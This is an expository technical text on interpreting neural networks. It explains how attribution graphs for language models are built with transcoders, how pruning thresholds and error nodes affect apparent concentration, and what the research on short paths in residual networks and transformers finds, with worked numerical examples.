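Kervadec and colleagues' traces treat a whole MLP as a single edge, so they can show that an MLP took part in a prediction but not what it contributed. Attribution graphs also cover one prompt at a time, but they divide the MLPs into much smaller units. Researchers usually prune these graphs until the remaining nodes hold a fixed share of the influence on the output, often 80%, so the number of nodes left directly measures concentration. Ameisen and colleagues described the procedure in 2025, and later papers use it with small changes.

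### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a separate network that approximates an MLP's output. It reads the MLP's input, activates a few units from a very large set, and adds up one vector per active unit. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

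Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and an average of 88 are active per token. When this transcoder completely replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues take three more steps to get a graph that matches the model exactly on one prompt.

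1. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, as in the path sums described earlier.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's active features.
3. Add an error node for each layer and token position. It supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation.

The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, everything is now linear. The weight of the edge from s to t is

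A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the input of t. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Each w already adds up every route from s to t through attention heads and residual connections, so a single edge here can stand for a great many head-by-head paths.

### From weights to influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and scale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. As in the backward random walk described earlier, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If Â is the matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

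B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I,

where the first term covers paths of one edge, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. If the graph has several output tokens, the method averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

Pruning first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the summed influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the summed score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and call the choice arbitrary.

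### A graph with five paths

Suppose the output receives +6 from feature f1, −3 from feature f2 and +1 directly from token e1. Feature f1 receives 4 from e1 and 1 from token e2, and f2 receives 1 from e1 and 4 from e2. If we take absolute values and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, the output's shares are 0.6 from f1, 0.3 from f2 and 0.1 from e1. The shares for f1 are 0.8 from e1 and 0.2 from e2, and for f2 they are 0.2 from e1 and 0.8 from e2.

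| Path | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| e1 → f1 → output | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| e2 → f2 → output | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| e2 → f1 → output | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| e1 → output | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| e1 → f2 → output | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

The influence of e1 is 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.64. The influences of f1, e2 and f2 are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.30, and the four add up to 1.90. In order of influence, the running total is 34% after e1, 65% after f1, 84% after e2 and 100% after f2. The published pseudocode keeps nodes whose running total is at most 80%, so it keeps only e1 and f1 (besides the output). Two paths survive, with strengths of 0.48 and 0.10, so the 80% threshold preserves 58% of the path strength.

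Part of the gap arises because the rule stops before the node that would cross the threshold. This matters in a graph this small but hardly at all in one with thousands of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead takes the smallest set that reaches 80%, which here would add e2 and preserve 70% of the path strength, still less than 80%.

The other reason applies to graphs of any size. Summed influence counts a path once for every node on it, so the total of 1.90 is the average number of edges per path. A path breaks if it loses any one of its nodes. If every path had three edges, removing nodes with 20% of the summed influence could destroy from 20% to 60% of the path strength, depending on whether the removed nodes lie on the same paths. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds can be read as shares of influence only "very roughly".

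The edge stage makes the loss harder to see because it rescales the inputs of the surviving nodes, so the shares in the pruned graph again add up to 1. The output now gets 86% of its input from f1 and 14% from e1. All three remaining edges survive the 98% threshold.

### How much pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues find that pruning with the default thresholds typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. If connections were spread evenly, a tenth of the nodes would have about a hundredth of the edges, so the edge stage seems to remove about four fifths of the edges left after node pruning while losing only 2% of the edge score. The pruned graphs are still large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

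The fractions depend on the total they are measured against. The full graph contains only active features, which are a tiny part of the transcoder. A tenth of the 88 features active on an average token is about one-millionth of all 10 million features.

Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four node thresholds. They measured completeness, the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence. For this test, they counted pruned nodes as error nodes.

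| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for two thirds of the completeness that 236 nodes reach. Going from 55 to 137 nodes adds 0.13 to completeness, and the next 99 nodes add 0.04. The traces show the same pattern of a small core and a long tail, although this result comes from a single prompt and the table shows no obvious place to stop adding nodes.

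Other graphs need a larger share of their nodes to reach higher influence thresholds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of the influence, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. If the smallest graphs before pruning are also the smallest after it, pruning keeps about a seventh to a third of the features.

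A fixed threshold also allows comparisons of concentration between parts of a model. *DifFRACT* (2026) built graphs for an image-generating transformer that processes image and text in separate streams. At the 80% threshold, the median graph kept 310 nodes when the target was an image feature and 493 when it was a text feature, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning. The paper attributes this to influence in the image stream being concentrated in a few features.

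### Paths that start at an error

Nothing feeds into an error node, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one, and the node's contents are unknown. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the replacement score as the total influence of the token embeddings on the output. Every path starts at either an embedding or an error node, so the rest of the influence comes from error nodes.

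Replacement counts only paths that avoid errors entirely, while completeness gives partial credit for each step. If every node took 90% of its input from sources other than errors, a five-step path would avoid errors 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. In the worked example, with the pruned nodes counted as errors, replacement is 0.58. Completeness is (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.74, if the output has a weight of 1 and only nodes with inputs count. The table gives scores for graphs before pruning.

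| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model, one prompt | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 prompts | Four cross-layer types | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The first two rows are from Ameisen and colleagues, the third is from Zhuo and colleagues, and the last is from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training transcoders. The prompts differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In Qwen3-8B, though, about 40% of the path strength starts at error nodes before any features are removed.

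Errors can also make a graph look more concentrated than the model is. A single error node stands for everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position, which could include the contributions of many features. A transcoder with no features would produce a graph with only one error node per layer and position, and that graph could easily need fewer nodes to reach 80% of the influence than a good transcoder's graph would. A small pruned graph is therefore informative only if the replacement score is high. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error, and they could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

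### Contributions that oppose the output

Influence ignores sign, so f2 has an influence of 0.30 in the worked example even though it lowers the output. With signs included, and assuming that each feature passes on its inputs in proportion, e1 contributes 4.8 through f1, −0.6 through f2 and 1 directly, which totals 5.2. Token e2 contributes 1.2 through f1 and −2.4 through f2, which totals −1.2. The net output is therefore 4, and e2 lowers it despite having 36% of the path strength. The pruned graph keeps 58% of the path strength but produces 5.8, or 145% of the net output, because the removed paths lowered the output overall.

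*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues against replacing signed contributions with their sizes or their positive parts. In a linear graph, contributions along different paths add together, even when the paths share edges, so a signed sum is well defined. But signed sums have the same problems as edge scores of mixed sign, so they don't provide a simple threshold for pruning.

How much opposition between contributions these shares hide depends on the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the sum of absolute contributions by the size of the net contribution, which would give 10/4 = 2.5 for the output in the worked example. This ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for edges, and the results were nearly the same in three networks trained from different random seeds. If transformers behave similarly,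 shares of absolute path strength describe the net output even less well than shares of absolute edge weight.

If one feature suppresses another to zero, the suppressed feature is inactive and has no node, so the graph doesn't show the suppression. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and places suppress "can't answer" features. One can find the suppressed features by comparing which features are active on similar prompts about known and unknown names.

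### Missing attention

As in the earlier "DAG" example, frozen attention can make a graph look simpler than the computation behind it. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph for the next word consists mainly of connections from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It does not show why the model attended to "Sally", which is that the word before it matched the current one.

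The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. In both cases, a very small part of the graph accounts for the prediction, partly because the graph leaves out the harder part of the computation.

### Does influence predict the effect of ablation?

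Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first on the activation of the second. The average rank correlation was 0.72, and few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. That is good evidence that the ranking is broadly right, though three things weaken it as support for shares of influence:

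- As with EAP scores, a good ranking does not mean that the sizes are right.
- The ablations kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they could not reveal effects that run through attention.
- With attention fixed, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear, because the edge weight comes from the same linear connection. Only the effects that pass through other features are a real test.

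A broader test compared how later layers responded to the same small change in the original model and in the version with frozen attention and transcoder features. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew over further layers, particularly in the size of the responses, which larger transcoders matched less well. Long paths multiply many such steps, so their strengths are probably less reliable than those of short ones.

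*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested nodes by copying their activations from one prompt into another and measuring how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Nodes on edges that survived several pruning settings moved it by 19.4 on average over 20 prompts, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes chosen to have similar influence. If influence captured a node's effect, the influence-matched nodes should have done about as well as the surviving ones. But a close match may have been impossible if the surviving edges already used the most influential nodes. The surviving nodes also had a smaller advantage when the prompts were corrupted in a different way, beating the influence-matched nodes on 13 of 20 prompts.

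### Changing the thresholds

Parekh pruned graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using several combinations of node and edge thresholds. On one prompt, thresholds of 60% for nodes and 95% for edges left 625 edges. The default of 80% and 98% left 6,917 edges, and 90% and 99% left 25,478. All three settings seem reasonable, but the largest graph has about 40 times as many edges as the smallest.

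The smallest graph held 78% of the total absolute edge weight, and the default graph, with eleven times as many edges, held 88%. These shares use raw weights, without scaling by node, so an edge into a feature with almost no influence counts as much as an equally heavy edge into the output. Parekh reports that 6,214 edges outside the smallest graph hold 45% of the total influence. The 78% and 45% can't be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%, and the concentration of this graph depends heavily on which total we use.

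To separate robust edges from those that depend on the threshold, Parekh keeps the edges that appear under every setting. When each setting's graph contains the next smaller one, as with the three above, the edges kept are those of the smallest graph. This happened on all 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts, so comparing the settings adds no information beyond the strictest one.

Combining a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, or the reverse, avoids this. Across nine such settings, pairs of graphs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Two graphs of equal size with that overlap would share about half their edges. Some of the disagreement is expected because the settings were meant to differ, but it shows that different combinations of node and edge thresholds select substantially different graphs.

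A grid of 25 settings on one prompt approximates a concentration curve. The 180 edges present under every setting accounted for 72% of the absolute weight, the 1,588 present under at least half of the settings accounted for 82%, and the 8,178 present under at least a fifth accounted for 90%.

### Changing the transcoder

The nodes also depend on the transcoder, a network trained separately from the model. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B. One fixes the number of active features at 10 per token in each of the 36 layers. Their own method fixes only the total, at 360 per token, and the division among layers is learned in training. It put about 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. The number of nodes at each depth in an attribution graph therefore depends partly on how the transcoder distributes its active features across layers.

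Scores also rise with the number of active features. The transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its 452 active features per token, compared with 289–360 for the others. More active features give influence more routes that avoid the error nodes, but they also add nodes to read.

Cross-layer transcoders tend to give simpler graphs than per-layer ones because they merge repeated features, which shortens the paths. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of Copenhagen features that ran through seven steps of the per-layer graph. The cross-layer graph merged these into features at layer 1. If the model actually strengthens the Copenhagen signal one layer at a time, the cross-layer graph makes the computation look more concentrated than it is.

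Splitting a feature has the opposite effect. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a single feature active on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but each feature they found covered only some of the prompts. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Suppose f1 in the worked example were split into two features, each with half its strength. Three features would then tie at 0.30, and the 80% rule would keep both tokens and one of the three. Whichever feature it kept, the surviving paths would have 40% of the path strength instead of 58%, even though the model's computation would be the same. To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand.

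Training the same transcoder twice can also give different nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of per-layer transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output directions (cosine similarity above 0.7). With about 32,000 features, 30% were shared. With about a million, 2% were shared, and these shared features accounted for 14% of all feature activations. Most of the shared features closely matched single neurons of the original MLP. Graphs built from the two transcoders for the same prompt could therefore have similar sizes and scores but consist largely of different features.

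## Short paths in residual networks

Attribution graphs represent long paths less reliably than short ones, which would matter little if long paths hardly contributed. The best-known argument that they contribute little comes from research on image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argued that a very deep image classifier trains mainly through its short paths. They compared the classifier to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are averaged.

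Their classifiers were residual networks, or ResNets. A ResNet is a stack of blocks. Each block has a few layers that scan the image with small filters, and it adds its output to its input. The sum works like a transformer's residual stream. A few "downsampling" blocks reduce the image's resolution, which divides the network into stages.

### Unrolling three blocks

If y₀ is the input and fᵢ is the function that block i computes, then yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). For three blocks, repeated substitution gives

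y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

= [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

= [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The input y₀ appears eight times in the last line, once for each path. One path skips every block, three pass through one block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. The number of length k is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), which counts the ways to choose k blocks out of n. Path lengths therefore follow the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses.

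The main network that Veit and colleagues studied has 110 layers in 54 blocks, which gives 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. The average path passes through 27 blocks, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Deleting a downsampling block did modest damage, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the ResNet leaves half of its paths intact, whereas VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks.

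Deleting several random blocks raised the error smoothly, from about 6% for the intact network to about 20% after ten deletions and much higher after twenty. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ paths, about one in a thousand of the original number. (The paper says roughly one in a million, which seems to be a mistake.) Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, even though it creates paths that did not exist during training. Real ensembles also get worse gradually as they lose members, and this similarity is the main evidence for the ensemble view.

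### Gradient along single paths

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient that individual paths carry to the trained network's input, to find out which path lengths matter in training.

1. Run a batch of images forward through the whole network.
2. Choose k blocks at random.
3. Run backward, passing the gradient only through the functions of those k blocks and only through the skip connections of the others.
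4. Record the size of the gradient that reaches the input.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks supplied almost all of the total gradient, although they make up only 0.45% of all paths.

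A single shrinkage factor is enough to reproduce this result. If each block multiplies the gradient by r, the total from paths of length k is proportional to C(54, k) · rᵏ, a binomial distribution with mean 54r/(1 + r). For r = 0.26, the mean is 11 blocks, and about 97% of the total comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. This is like the earlier ten-step chain, but with 54 steps and shares of about 0.8 for the skip and 0.2 for the block.

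The gradient is therefore concentrated in a small fraction of the paths, but that 0.45% is still about 80 trillion paths, too many to list. Under the single-factor model, the strongest path, which skips every block, has about 0.0004% of the total, and the effective number of paths is about 9 × 10¹¹.

Multiplying sizes by counts also assumes that the gradients from different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, N gradients of equal size would add up to about √N times the size of one, not N times. Long paths would lose the most because there are so many of them, and with r = 0.26 the total would peak at about 3 blocks instead of 11. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, treat the contributions of different paths through individual neurons as uncorrelated, but only for untrained networks with random weights. The paths that contribute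 most of the gradient may therefore be shorter than 5 to 17 blocks.

Veit and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a new network only on short paths. They used 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so the paths had an average length of 11.5. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### How many paths survive a deletion

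If someone deletes d blocks from a network of n, a path of length x survives only if it avoids all of them. The surviving fraction is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves C(44, 10) / C(54, 10) of the paths of length 10 intact, or about 2.5 billion out of 23.9 billion.

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
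| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.55% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.035% | 0.0000003% |

Deletion mostly removes long paths, and Veit and colleagues give this as the reason the network copes with losing ten blocks. They point out that many paths of 5 to 17 blocks survive, but most paths of these lengths are removed too. With r = 0.26, the surviving paths carry only about 10% of the original total gradient, yet the network still classifies about 80% of images correctly. The paths may be highly redundant, or the deleted blocks may have contributed little.

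### From gradient to prediction

A path that delivers little gradient can still contribute a lot to a prediction, as the edge above the cap does in the earlier example. The measurements also cover only the gradient at the input. A block near the output has few blocks after it, so its weights receive their gradient through much shorter paths.

Even the gradient along a short path depends on the whole network. The measurement first runs the images through all 54 blocks, and the blocks' activations determine how much gradient each one passes back. A five-block path in the backward pass therefore differs from a separate five-block network.

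The retraining experiment shows that a network can learn CIFAR-10 without sending gradients along long paths, but not that long paths contribute nothing to the finished network's predictions. The procedure closely resembles stochastic depth, which drops random blocks for each training batch but uses all of them at test time. If Veit and colleagues also tested with every block in place, the long paths were present when the network reached 5.96% error. Dropping blocks also reduces overfitting, so it could have hidden some loss of accuracy from the missing long-path gradients.

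### Nonlinear blocks

The unrolled expression is exact, but one cannot separate it into eight independent functions. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, object that

f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) ≠ f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀))

when f₂ is nonlinear. The earlier unit that outputs x + y − 1 is an example. If x is y₀, y is f₁(y₀) and both are 1, the left side is 1, but both terms on the right are 0. Block 2 never acts on the output of block 1 alone, so there are no separate sub-networks for the two paths. Wu and colleagues count only n + 1 sub-networks, the input and one for each block, which makes 55 for the 54-block network, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths.

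This objection doesn't apply to the gradient. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* writes the gradient through B blocks as a product of factors (I + Jᵢ), where I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of block i at its actual input. Expanding the product gives exactly 2ᴮ terms, one per path. The paths that Veit and colleagues sampled are terms of this sum, although all the terms depend on the same forward pass.

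However, the division into skip and block is partly a choice. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) points out that one can write any layer f as s + (f − s) for any function s, and call s the skip. If s is the layer as it was before training, even a network without skip connections has 2ᴮ paths, and most of the gradient may come from short ones. Path length then counts the layers where a path goes through f − s, the change made by training, rather than the layers that process the image.

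One can also expand the output into separate terms approximately. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a small number λ and derive

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

for input z and block functions Fᵢ. The λ² terms, of which a 54-block network has 1,431, look like paths through two blocks. But they multiply the first block's output by the second block's derivative at z, instead of feeding that output into the second block. Later terms need higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. The expansion is a good guide to the network only if its blocks make small changes. Dherin and Munn regard it as a mathematical basis for the ensemble view, but they also note that the paths share parameters, unlike the members of a normal ensemble.

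### Other explanations for the deletion results

Counting paths can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. Every block is on exactly half of the paths, and deleting any one block removes the same fraction of paths at each length. If path counts determined the damage, all deletions would be equally harmful, but in the original experiment, deleting downsampling blocks did more damage than deleting other blocks.

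Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found a much larger exception. They repeated the single-block deletions on four designs. A 110-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet lost little accuracy, as before. In two designs without trainable layers between stages, deleting one of the first few blocks was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had minimal effect. These effects match how much each block changes its input. In those two designs, the first block's output was up to twice the size of its input, and most later blocks made relatively small changes.

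Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, explain the effect of deleting a block by the size of its output, without mentioning an ensemble. Before any effect on later blocks, deleting a block changes the sum by exactly that block's output. In their 110-layer ResNet, each block's output was tiny compared with its input, except in the first block of each stage. The average output size also fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth as networks got deeper, so each deletion should matter less.

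Another explanation is that blocks refine a shared estimate. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, ask how a layer could work in so many sub-networks when its input differs in each. They suggest that the first block in a stage roughly estimates a set of features and later blocks improve the estimate. Deleting a later block then leaves the blocks after it with a slightly noisier version of the same features. Swapping two blocks should be fairly harmless too, particularly since Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of matching dimensions, which keeps the swaps within a stage. Later blocks might also compensate for a missing one, a form of self-repair.

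These accounts all predict a smooth rise in error, so a smooth rise is weak evidence for an ensemble. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, use the ensemble picture but say that a residual network is not a real ensemble because its members depend on each other. They add that the picture doesn't explain why deep ResNets are more accurate than actual ensembles of standard networks.

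Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tried to support the ensemble view by building a shallow network with many functions side by side in each block. With 14 layers and ten functions per block, its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of parameters. A path can skip each of the shallow network's six blocks or pass through one of the block's ten functions, so there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths. The ResNets have about ten billion times as many. The similar errors are good evidence that CIFAR-10 does not require long paths, but they can't show that the deep networks avoid using them. They also suggest that the number of paths has little to do with accuracy. Some depth still helps, since an 8-layer version with 23 functions per block had a higher error of 7.37%.

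### When short paths dominate

Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and spread across a batch of images, favours short paths in ResNets even before training. De and Smith (2020) analysed its effect in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. In an untrained network, each block adds about the same variance to a growing sum, so block ℓ supplies 1/(ℓ + 1) of the sum's variance at that point. If we treat each fraction as the probability that a random backward walk enters the block instead of skipping it, and ignore downsampling, the walk enters an average of 3.6 blocks in a 54-block network.

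De and Smith checked this by removing normalisation and multiplying each block's output by a number learned during training. When this number started at 1, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. When it started at one over the square root of the number of blocks, the 1,000-layer network reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.6% with batch normalisation. Such deep networks seem to be trainable because their block outputs are small, which makes the long paths weak.

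Weight may shift to longer paths during training. In Littwin and Wolf's analysis, the weight has nearly the same distribution over path lengths as in the single-factor model above, but the factor r (which they call β) grows as the network trains. The weight peaks at a path length of r/(1 + r) times the full depth, which is 9% of the depth for r = 0.1 and two thirds for r = 2. The analysis relies on assumptions that they admit are false, such as that different paths have independent inputs. However, when they trained a 10-layer ResNet on artificial data, the learned scales in its batch normalisation grew as predicted.

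How much gradients shrink with path length also depends on a network's depth and width. Wu and colleagues repeated the single-path gradient measurements and found much smaller gradients on long paths than on short ones in ResNets with 101, 110 and 152 layers. In their own shallower and wider network, Model A, gradients were more similar across path lengths, so skip connections do not always produce the decay that Veit and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues reasoned that blocks beyond the effective depth do not train properly together. The best of their networks has 17 blocks, the upper end of the 5-to-17 range. Their shallower design outperformed a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

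## Length and number of contributing paths in transformers

Veit and colleagues' evidence for short paths comes from image classifiers. A transformer's layers also add their outputs to a running sum, so short paths might dominate in language models too. Some studies measure paths, while others measure only each layer's total contribution, which combines every path through that layer.

### Influence by path length

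Attribution graphs allow a direct measurement, because one can sort their path strengths by length. The influence matrix described earlier is a sum of powers of Â, the matrix of input shares, with one power for each path length. Ameisen and colleagues stop the sum at length ℓ and take the entries that lead from the input tokens e to the output:

P(ℓ) = Σₑ (Â + Â² + … + Â^ℓ)[output, e].

This is the influence of all paths with at most ℓ edges. Dividing it by its value for unlimited ℓ gives these paths' share of the total influence.

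In the earlier graph with five paths, the direct path has a strength of 0.10 and the four two-edge paths have a combined strength of 0.90. P(1) is therefore 0.10, P(2) is 1, and the mean length is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 = 1.9. This method counts edges, so a path straight from a token to the output has length 1, and the average path in the example passes through 0.9 features.

On a prompt about capital cities, the mean path length in the 18-layer model was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The average path was therefore short, passing through 1.3 or 2.7 features respectively, although the model has MLPs in 17 layers.

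These figures probably understate the true lengths. Attention heads along an edge don't add to its length, and frozen attention leaves out the steps that determine where a head attends. The average also covers only paths that reach an input token, and long paths are more likely to end at an error node first. Error nodes account for more of the influence in per-layer graphs, so 3.7 is probably further below the true length than 2.3 is.

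A graph can have many paths even if their average length is short. With 10 input tokens and 1,000 active features, it can have 10,000 paths of two edges and about five million paths of three edges.

### How cross-layer features shorten paths

Suppose three MLPs in a row amplify the same signal. The first adds 1 to the residual stream, the second reads that 1 and adds another, and the third reads the total of 2 and adds 2. A per-layer transcoder needs one feature for each MLP, so four paths of equal strength reach the output. They have 2, 3, 3 and 4 edges, for a mean length of 3. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads the stream at the first layer and writes 1, 1 and 2 to the three MLP outputs, so every path has two edges.

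This is how the cross-layer graph merged the chain of Copenhagen features mentioned earlier. Merging makes the graph easier to trace, because a missing feature in the middle can't break the chain. But it can also hide computation. The per-layer graph shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph shows neither step.

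*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. The usual sparsity penalty can encourage this because it penalizes active features, and one merged feature often incurs a smaller penalty than a chain. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

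The 2.3 figure could therefore reflect the training penalty as much as the model. The per-layer figure avoids this problem, but it counts repeated strengthening of one signal as several steps.

### Paths through two blocks of a vision transformer

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* measures paths without a transcoder. It multiplies the derivatives along a path and averages the product over blends of a baseline input and the real input, much as EAP-IG does for edges. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in output, so groups of paths are comparable on the same scale.

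One experiment used ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, with the average training image as the baseline. In each block, a path goes through one of 12 heads or bypasses them all, so any two blocks divide the paths into 13 × 13 = 169 groups. In 144 of these groups, the paths go through a head in both blocks.

| Blocks | Largest part of the output (pill bottle images) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Paths that bypass the heads in block 1 and use one in block 5 |
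| 5 and 10 | Paths that use a head in block 5 and bypass those in block 10 |
| 1 and 10 | Paths that bypass the heads in both, with nearly the whole output |

Paths through two heads had a small net contribution, which fits the short-path view. This held at blocks 1 and 5 for all four image classes tested. However, their total is small partly because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancel, so these longer paths were not inactive. The experiment also gives little evidence about total path length, since a path that bypasses two blocks can still use heads in the other ten and any of the MLPs.

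The same work looked at how many paths matter in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A neuron in the first hidden layer has 16,384 paths to a given output through the next two layers. The fraction of these paths needed to reproduce the neuron's pattern of effects was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of downstream neurons needed. But there are 64 times as many paths as downstream neurons, so the number of paths to inspect is probably about the same as the number of neurons.

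### Attention without MLPs

A theoretical case for short paths in transformers comes from Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*. They leave out the MLPs, so the path sum is exact once the attention patterns are fixed. With L layers of H heads, there are

C(L, ℓ) · H^ℓ

paths through exactly ℓ heads. Most paths are therefore long. With GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads, the average path passes through 11.1 heads, and only about 0.013% of paths pass through six or fewer.

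Their main theorem concerns networks that also lack skip connections. If r measures how far the token vectors are from all being identical, each layer turns r into at most c · r³, where c depends on the sizes of the weights and the number of heads. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.5, the upper bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007, so the token vectors are nearly identical after three layers. The cube arises because similar tokens produce nearly uniform attention patterns, which then make the tokens even more similar.

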